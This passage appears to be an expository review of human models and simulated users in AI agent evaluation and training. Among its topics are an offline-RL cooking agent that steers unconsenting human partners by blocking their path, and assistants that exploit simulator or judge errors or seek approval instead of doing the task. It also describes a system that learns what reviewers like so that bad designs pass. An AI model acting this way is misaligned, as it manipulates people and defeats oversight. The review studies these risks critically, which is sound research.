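Small changes to the simulator's prompt had mixed effects. Telling the simulator to be less polite improved calibration for speakers of African American English and for participants in India and Kenya, but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English and for Nigerians. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased the error by 8.6 points.

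### Resemblance and accuracy come apart

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared many more simulators. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with three different people for each task. They then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

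The system succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most simulators, reaching up to 77.8 per cent, because the simulated customers were easier to serve. In one retail task, GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave full, polite answers and finished in three turns, while a person gave short fragments and took eight. Across all tasks, 29.0 per cent of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0 per cent of GPT-4o's.

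The researchers scored resemblance by comparing how often people and simulators did various things. For a behaviour with frequency *M* in the simulator and *H* in people, the score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 per cent of its messages and people in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a score of 100 × 30.6/64.3, or about 48. The four measures cover style, how customers give information, requests for clarification and reactions to mistakes. The table gives the average, calculated from the four published scores, next to the calibration error. The top row compares groups of people with one another.

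| Customer | Resemblance to people, out of 100 | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 91.7 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.7 | 9.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 58.1 | 33.9 |
| UserLM-8B | 54.6 | 14.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.3 | 8.1 |

As a simulated customer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much less like a person than GPT-5.1 did, but the success rates with it were less than half as far from the rates with people as GPT-5.1's were. They were as close as the rates with another group of people. Seshadri and colleagues' results for a different agent and simulator are less encouraging, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy might not carry over to another agent. For example, an assistant that is poor at asking for missing details would probably benefit more from a customer who offers them unprompted than an assistant that is good at asking.

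A simulator that is harder for an assistant to work with is not necessarily more realistic. One example is UserLM, the model trained to write users' messages. Its developers presented an assistant's lower success with it as more realistic. In τ-bench, the agent also succeeded less often with UserLM and the three other specialised simulators than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. UserLM sometimes began a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

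Telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person did not solve the problem either. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration when the agent made mistakes. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13 per cent of its messages, compared with 6 per cent for people. Its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

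The study also found that participants' judgements of success often differed from τ-bench's. In 70.6 per cent of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, the participant thought the agent had succeeded. In a third of those it marked as successes, the participant thought the agent had failed or only partly succeeded. Neither judgement is fully reliable. Customers can't see whether the agent changed the wrong item in the database, while the automatic check accepts only one final result and gives full marks for a correct refusal that leaves the customer without what they wanted. Simulated customers can't replace people's opinions here because their ratings are too high. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55 per cent of the scale.

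The human sample has limits as well. The researchers used a language model to reject conversations in which participants had not played their part properly. In a check of 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that one researcher had accepted, so it may have removed some clumsy but genuine behaviour.

### Ranking assistants by simulation

Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulators rank agents correctly, because people in each study worked with only one agent. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) addressed this question with nine assistants. Its 107 paid participants held 909 conversations, either to get help with a mathematics problem or to write a document such as an email or a story, and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user with the same assistants and, in a separate role, rated the simulated conversations.

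The ratings were compared using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The rankings covered 27 groups of conversations, one for each combination of assistant and mathematics difficulty (three levels) or document type (three kinds). An ordinary prompt gave a correlation of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of a real user, with details such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. Both improvements were statistically significant.

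Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the rating model. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with the participants' own at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for document writing. Replacing real participants with simulated ones therefore reduced accuracy only a little in tutoring, but more in document writing.

These are the most favourable results of the three comparisons, but the correlation for documents is easier to achieve than it looks. Participants gave seven of the nine assistants similar ratings and rated only the two Phi-3 models clearly lower. Those two account for 6 of the 27 groups. If people put these six groups last, a simulator that also put them last but ranked the other 21 at random would still have an average correlation of

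(6 × 10.5² + 21 × 3²) / 1,638 ≈ 0.52,

where 10.5 and 3 are the distances of the two sets' average ranks from the overall average, and 1,638 is the total squared distance of all 27 ranks. The ordinary prompt did hardly better than this. The profiles did, which suggests that they helped to distinguish between assistants of similar quality.

The profiles came from the same conversations that the simulator was meant to reproduce. A user's impatience may have been a reaction to a poor assistant, in which case the profile contains a hint about the rating. Dou and colleagues later used the same set of profiles to test 18 assistants, including newer ones, so such hints don't affect the comparison between them. But no people tested the newer assistants. In tutoring, the simulated student reached the right answer 48 per cent of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 84 per cent with Phi-4, a much smaller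 model. Without a test with people, we cannot tell whether Gemini really was the worse tutor in this setting, which allowed it almost no reasoning before each reply, or was a poor match for the simulated student.

### When a comparison carries over to people

The main arguments for simulators are cost and repeatability. In Dou and colleagues' study, a tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and 9 cents with the best simulator. A developer can also give every assistant the same set of simulated users each time, while a new human trial brings new participants. Repeatability matters because people's experiences vary so much. When two participants worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer in 35 per cent of pairs.

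Because a simulator is repeatable, it is useful for comparing versions of a system even if its success rates are wrong. If it overstates success by 14 points for both versions, the error cancels when the developer subtracts one rate from the other. The comparison fails when the error differs between versions. Suppose one assistant asks for missing details and succeeds with 65 per cent of people, while another never asks and succeeds with 50 per cent. Asking brings no benefit with a simulated customer who volunteers everything, so the first assistant might succeed 75 per cent of the time and the second 78 per cent, and a developer relying on those rates would choose the assistant that does worse with people.

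Simulated tests can support a claim that one version of an agent is better than another with a particular kind of user, especially when the versions handle conversations in similar ways. They can also find real faults, such as an agent cancelling the wrong order after a plausible request, even if few customers would phrase the request that way. They do not show how often the agent will succeed with the public or whether it serves different groups equally well. Agreement between several simulators helps rule out a quirk of one model, but many language models are excessively polite and cooperative in the same way.

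Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing systems widely by simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and difficult tasks to see whether the ranking holds. With 200 human conversations for each of two agents and success rates around 64 per cent, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.64 × 0.36/200), or nearly 5 points. A check of this size can confirm a 15-point lead, but it is too imprecise to show whether a 3-point lead in simulation holds with people.

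## What happens when people adapt and training exploits the model

A human model can predict recorded behaviour accurately and still be a poor training partner. One reason is that people change how they act as they get to know an agent, while most human models stay the same. Another is that training reinforces whatever behaviour earns the most reward with the model, including behaviour that works only because the model is wrong.

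### Partners who learn

People in the 2019 Overcooked trial learned to step aside for self-play agents that did not give way, but a fixed clone of human behaviour cannot learn this. Carroll and colleagues note that the agent they trained with such a clone therefore could not discover that partners adapt, or take advantage of it. They suggest giving the human model a memory or building in an explicit account of how people learn.

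If an agent trains with a model of a person that never learns, it can miss a routine that would earn more with real people. Suppose the agent can follow a familiar routine that earns 10 points a minute, or a new one that earns 4 points a minute for the three minutes a person needs to understand it and 14 afterwards. In a ten-minute session with a person, the familiar routine earns 100 points and the new one earns 3 × 4 + 7 × 14 = 110. With a clone that never learns, the new routine earns only 40, so training favours the familiar one. In a five-minute session, the familiar routine is the better choice even with a person, by 50 points to 40. A developer therefore needs to know how quickly people learn as well as how they play at first.

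Several methods already allow for partners who change. LOLA, designed for games between artificial agents, estimates how the other player will update its policy and takes this into account. LILI learns a compact description of the partner's strategy and how it changes from one game to the next. But *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) points out that LILI was trained and tested with scripted partners, and that it assumes a partner's strategy changes only between games.

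### Steering a partner with a plate

If people respond to what an agent does, the agent can also learn to influence them. Hong and colleagues trained a cooking agent to do this with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed set of recordings without a simulator or a practice partner. The algorithm estimates how much reward each action leads to and can combine parts of different games. In one recording, a player puts a plate on the counter after changing their mind. In another, a player notices a plate nearby and picks it up, abandoning their previous plan. The algorithm can learn from these two events that leaving a plate near a partner may get them to serve the soup, even if nobody in the recordings tried it.

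The researchers recorded 20 ordinary games between people, and five in which one player had a secret reward for moving ingredients onto counters. They then changed the scoring so that soups counted double in one kitchen if the human delivered them, and in another if they contained only tomatoes. Ten people played with the agents without knowing about these bonuses, so the agents had to guide them.

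Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* reports that the agent's average score was 220 in the delivery task and 165 in the tomato task. The first score was about 50 per cent higher than that of the best comparison method, and the second was about twice as high. The comparison methods were a clone of all the recordings, a clone of the best ones, and an agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

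In one delivery game, the agent left a plate beside the person and went to fetch ingredients, and the person put down an onion to serve the soup. Hong and colleagues found no example of this manoeuvre in the recordings. They also report that teams scored much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, which they take as a sign of improving coordination. That evidence is weak because every game starts with empty pots, so the first soup takes time with any partner.

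A second experiment tested whether an agent could change people's strategies for longer. As in GAMMA, a hidden variable *z* represents the partner's strategy, but here it can change during a game. A neural network estimates *z* from the partner's recent behaviour, with a penalty on sudden jumps, and the agent uses the estimate to choose its moves. In the tomato task, the agent blocked the way to the onions until the person headed for the tomatoes, then went back to its own work. Estimating the partner's strategy improved scores by roughly 50 per cent on average, according to Science News.

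The researchers then paired the same agents with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever the agent did. All the agents scored about the same. This is much better evidence of influence than the rising scores, because it suggests that the new agent's advantage with people came from changing how those people played. However, the sample was only ten people, each of whom played several games with every agent.

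Steering raised the team's score, but participants had not agreed to it. Micah Carroll, who led the 2019 study, told Science News that blocking a partner's path could be seen as a form of coercion, and that people have no way to tell such a system what kinds of influence they accept. An agent that could talk might mention the bonus and let the person decide. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong goal could use the same abilities to make people do worse.

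### How small errors add up

A more accurate human model should reduce the risk that an agent learns the wrong behaviour in training, but high accuracy at each step guarantees little over a long task. Let *h* be a person's policy and *m* the model's. Suppose that in every situation *h* and *m* differ by at most ε in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each action. If the person goes left 61 per cent of the time, the model goes left 60 per cent of the time, and both otherwise go right, the total variation is 0.01.

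An agent with policy π could play one game with the person and another with the model, with all other chance events the same. If the person's and the model's policies differ by at most ε, it is possible to draw an action from each so that the actions match with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as they match, the two games remain identical and the same argument applies to the next step. After *H* steps, the games are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^*H*.

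Identical games earn the same total reward. If the games have diverged, their rewards can differ by at most *R*, the maximum total, assuming that the minimum is zero. The average rewards therefore satisfy

|J(π, *h*) − J(π, *m*)| ≤ *R* [1 − (1 − ε)^*H*].

The table gives this limit as a share of the maximum reward.

| Steps in the task | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
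| 400 | 98% | 33% |

A standard game of Overcooked lasts 400 steps, so a model that is off by 0.01 in every situation gives almost no guarantee about the score with people. To limit the difference between scores with the model and with people to 10 per cent, the error in each situation, ε, would have to be about 0.00026. If training finds the agent that scores best with the model, that agent's score with people can still fall short of the best possible by up to twice the limit, because the score with the model may be too high for the chosen agent and too low for a better one.

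These are worst-case figures. An agent would lose 98 per cent only if almost any mismatch could turn a perfect game into a worthless one, which is rarely the case in Overcooked. A rough clone can therefore still be useful, as one was in the 2019 trial, but only tests with people can show whether a particular one is.

### Why training finds the errors

The limit also requires ε to hold in every situation the new agent creates, and recordings of people playing together may not include those situations. Suppose a model's error is 0.01 in most situations but 0.5 when plates cover the counters, which happens in one recorded step out of a thousand. Its average error on the recordings is about 0.0105, so it appears accurate. If the model delivers soup unusually quickly when the counters are covered, an agent that trains with it will learn to cover them with plates. Once the counters are covered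 in half the steps, the average error is about 0.26.

If people learn during the game, a "situation" must also include what has happened so far. A model might accurately predict a newcomer's moves but mispredict the same person's moves after ten minutes with a stubborn agent, even if the kitchen looks exactly the same.

Training can be misleading even if the model's errors aren't biased towards any particular behaviour. Suppose that 100 policies would all score 50 with people, but the model adds a random error to each simulated score, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10. The best simulated score will be about 75, so a developer who chooses that policy will overestimate its score with people by about 25 points.

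One remedy is to make training more cautious where data are missing. Hong and colleagues trained their cooking agent with conservative Q-learning, an algorithm that lowers the estimated value of actions the recordings do not support. This makes the agent less likely to rely on untested predictions, but it can also make the agent avoid unusual actions that people would have welcomed.

### When good predictions do not reveal what people want

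An assistant may also use a human model to infer someone's goals from their actions, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. A model can predict every action perfectly and still be misleading about the person's goals. For example, a cook who never uses tomatoes may dislike them or may not have noticed them. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in that kitchen, but only a cook who hasn't noticed the tomatoes would want the assistant to point them out.

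Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into actions. An observer can learn only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*). The same policy is compatible with very different people:

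- someone who wants to do exactly what they do and always chooses the best action
- someone who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action
- someone who wants nothing and acts this way regardless.

Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner is unrestricted. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because each explanation can still account for everything they do. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the three explanations above are about as simple as any explanation can be, whereas a realistic account of human wants and biases is more complex. Reversing both the wants and the planner in that account adds hardly any complexity.

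The simplicity part of the argument is not a complete proof, because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring complexity. Still, it means an assistant needs assumptions about how people's choices relate to their wants, and data on behaviour cannot supply those assumptions. People make such assumptions about one another all the time, and often agree about who is acting irrationally.

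Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better actions more often but sometimes make random mistakes. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested what happens when this assumption is wrong. In one example, a simulated person can see only a few steps ahead, so they go to a small nearby reward instead of a larger one beyond that range. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. Across the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality reduced the accuracy of the inferences far more than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made people's goals easier to infer.

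In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a nearly correct model of a person can still lead to large errors in the goals inferred from their behaviour. When actions are continuous, the person's policy can be as close as one likes to the assumed model in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred goal can exceed half its largest possible value. Their proof changes the person's action probabilities only in intervals around the recorded actions. These intervals are too narrow to affect the policy much overall, but they contain all the observer's evidence.

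They consider such a case unlikely in practice and prove a more encouraging result for better-behaved policies. Let θ be the numbers that describe the person's true goal and θ̃ the observer's estimate. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × (average KL divergence between the person's policy and the model's),

where the divergence is averaged over the situations the person reaches. The constant *c* comes from an assumption that, roughly, an action which becomes less likely as a reward grows never becomes more likely again as it grows further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla does not switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Halving the model's divergence halves the limit on the squared error, but if behaviour barely depends on the goal, *c* is small and the limit is loose.

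Experiments with simulated biases agreed with this result. In a spacecraft-landing game, Hong and colleagues also inferred the position of the landing pad from the actions of pilots who were still learning to fly. The estimates gradually became less accurate as the pilots' behaviour moved further from that of the assumed expert.

They then recorded ten people, who often misjudged gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. They trained a clone on these flights and treated it as the true human. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the assumed model moved from an expert pilot towards the clone. But the observer had to infer only one number, and the clone may have been simpler than the people it copied.

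Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They calculate exactly how far behaviour can differ from an assumed model before the error in the inferred reward exceeds a chosen limit, and find that very mild differences can lead to very large errors. Hong and colleagues' guarantee still holds, but only under assumptions that fail even in some simple navigation problems and are hard to verify for real people.

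### Training assistants with simulated users

Developers increasingly train conversational assistants with language models that play the user, and this can help real people. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after an assistant's reply and rewards replies that help in the long run. In a study with 201 people, the method raised users' satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 per cent.

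In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of simulator matters by training several copies of one small assistant and varying only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages, as in UserLM. Other language models scored each complete conversation, and those scores served as the reward.

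The researchers then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. People chose the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator over the original assistant 50.6 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 46.5 to 54.9), so the training had no detectable benefit. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the original 58.1 per cent of the time (54.3 to 61.8) and over the one trained with the role-playing simulator 57.3 per cent of the time (53.4 to 61.1).

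The role-play training looked very different in simulated tests. The table shows the judges' average scores, out of 100, for each assistant's conversations with three of the simulators. The "newer" simulator learned from a separate, later set of human conversations, and no assistant trained with it.

| Simulator used in the test | Original assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with role-play and personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
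|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Newer fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with role-play gained 20 points with its own simulator but only 12 with the two fine-tuned ones. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained 20 to 22 points with all three. Suh and colleagues conclude that the first assistant had partly adapted to the quirks of its own simulator, and that testing with unfamiliar simulators can reveal this. But this assistant still gained 12 points with the unfamiliar simulators and showed no gain with people. Some of the 12-point gain may come from exploiting the language-model judges' errors, which training also rewards.

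The difference between the two kinds of training grew as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator went on, which is consistent with small mismatches building up. It was largest for open-ended work such as creative writing and was not statistically significant for mathematics and coding, where the user's reactions matter less. Larger role-playing models did not reliably produce better assistants, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did. This suggests that the role-playing models lacked information about how people behave, not just ability.

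Training with role-play can still be useful. CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, and the assistant it trained helped people, though the assistant and reward were different. Suh and colleagues found that adding personas and real opening messages to role-play improved results on WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, but they did not test those versions with people.

A simulator fine-tuned on human conversations can still face situations its training data doesn't cover. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned from people talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As training changes the assistant, it may start to write replies unlike any those people saw, and the simulator's reactions to them become guesses. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator as the assistant changes, or starting from a real conversation and simulating only a few more turns so that errors have less time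 to accumulate.

Other studies have found more direct signs of exploitation. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained customer-service agents with two versions of the same simulated customer, one with varied replies and one with highly predictable ones. The agent trained with the predictable customer earned more reward in training but did worse on the benchmark τ²-bench. The reward depended on the final state of a database, so the agent could not have earned it by flattering a judge. It may have learned phrases that prompted the customer to give extra hints, or its training may have had too little variety.

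Training can also exploit a simulator that agrees too readily. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that if simulated users accept an assistant's mistakes, the assistant can learn to seek approval at the expense of doing the task. The paper proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users before using it to train the assistant.

Two studies from October 2026 reported gains but did not measure them with real users. *MIMESIS* (2026) built a simulator from human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with nine other user models. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), every simulator improved the assistant's results on WildBench, including one that was only prompted. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant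 trained with plain role-play also improved slightly on WildBench, winning 55.4 per cent of comparisons with the original assistant, but people did not prefer it. Gains on WildBench are therefore encouraging but do not show that users will notice a difference.

### Should AI systems model people at all?

The problems described so far come from inaccurate human models. Kumar and Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2019 that accurate models are also dangerous in very capable AI. A system that can predict which mistakes people make, what they overlook and how they respond to pressure has most of what it needs to manipulate them. A fault in its goals or programming could do more harm than the same fault in a system that knows little about people.

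The cooking experiment illustrates how learning to predict people can also help an agent influence them. Hong and colleagues' agent learned from ordinary games between people, and the researchers only had to change its reward for it to start directing its partner. However, agents can also influence people without a human model. Self-play agents in Overcooked, which had learned nothing about people, made their human partners give way by refusing to move.

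Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about checking an AI's work. Suppose half of a system's designs for a city's transport are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good designs and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Then 90 per cent of the approved designs are good. But if the system has learned what reviewers like, and they approve 80 per cent of its bad designs, only 53 per cent of the approved designs are good, even though the reviewers are just as careful as before.

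They therefore recommend more research on safe AI that does not model people, while acknowledging several difficulties. Such a system may be hard to put to use, because people's wishes are the main source of information about what would be useful. Even designing a transport network involves predicting how passengers will behave. Human models may also give better results, so developers who avoid them could fall behind.

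Another objection is that avoiding human models could make AI less safe. If people supervise how a system reasons, and not only its results, it will learn about them from their feedback. Preventing this would mean giving up much of that supervision. How practical it is to avoid human models also depends heavily on the task. A system for physics or engineering can work with little knowledge of people, but one for sales or marketing cannot.

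Cooperative AI, like sales and unlike physics, requires predicting people, but developers can still limit what an agent learns about them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect a system trained in generated virtual worlds to learn less about people than one trained on human text and video. This gives developers a safety reason to prefer synthetic partners where they work well enough. A cooking agent trained with artificial partners learns nothing about how to flatter or frighten someone, but an assistant built on a language model has already learned something about this, whichever simulator its developers use.

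Developers could instead try to prohibit manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest defining it as pushing someone into situations where their choices serve their own goals very badly. By this definition, leaving a plate near a partner who wants a high score is not manipulation, but persuading a tired customer to buy something they will regret could be. However, to apply the definition, the agent has to know what the person wants, and it cannot work that out from their behaviour without further assumptions, however much data it has.
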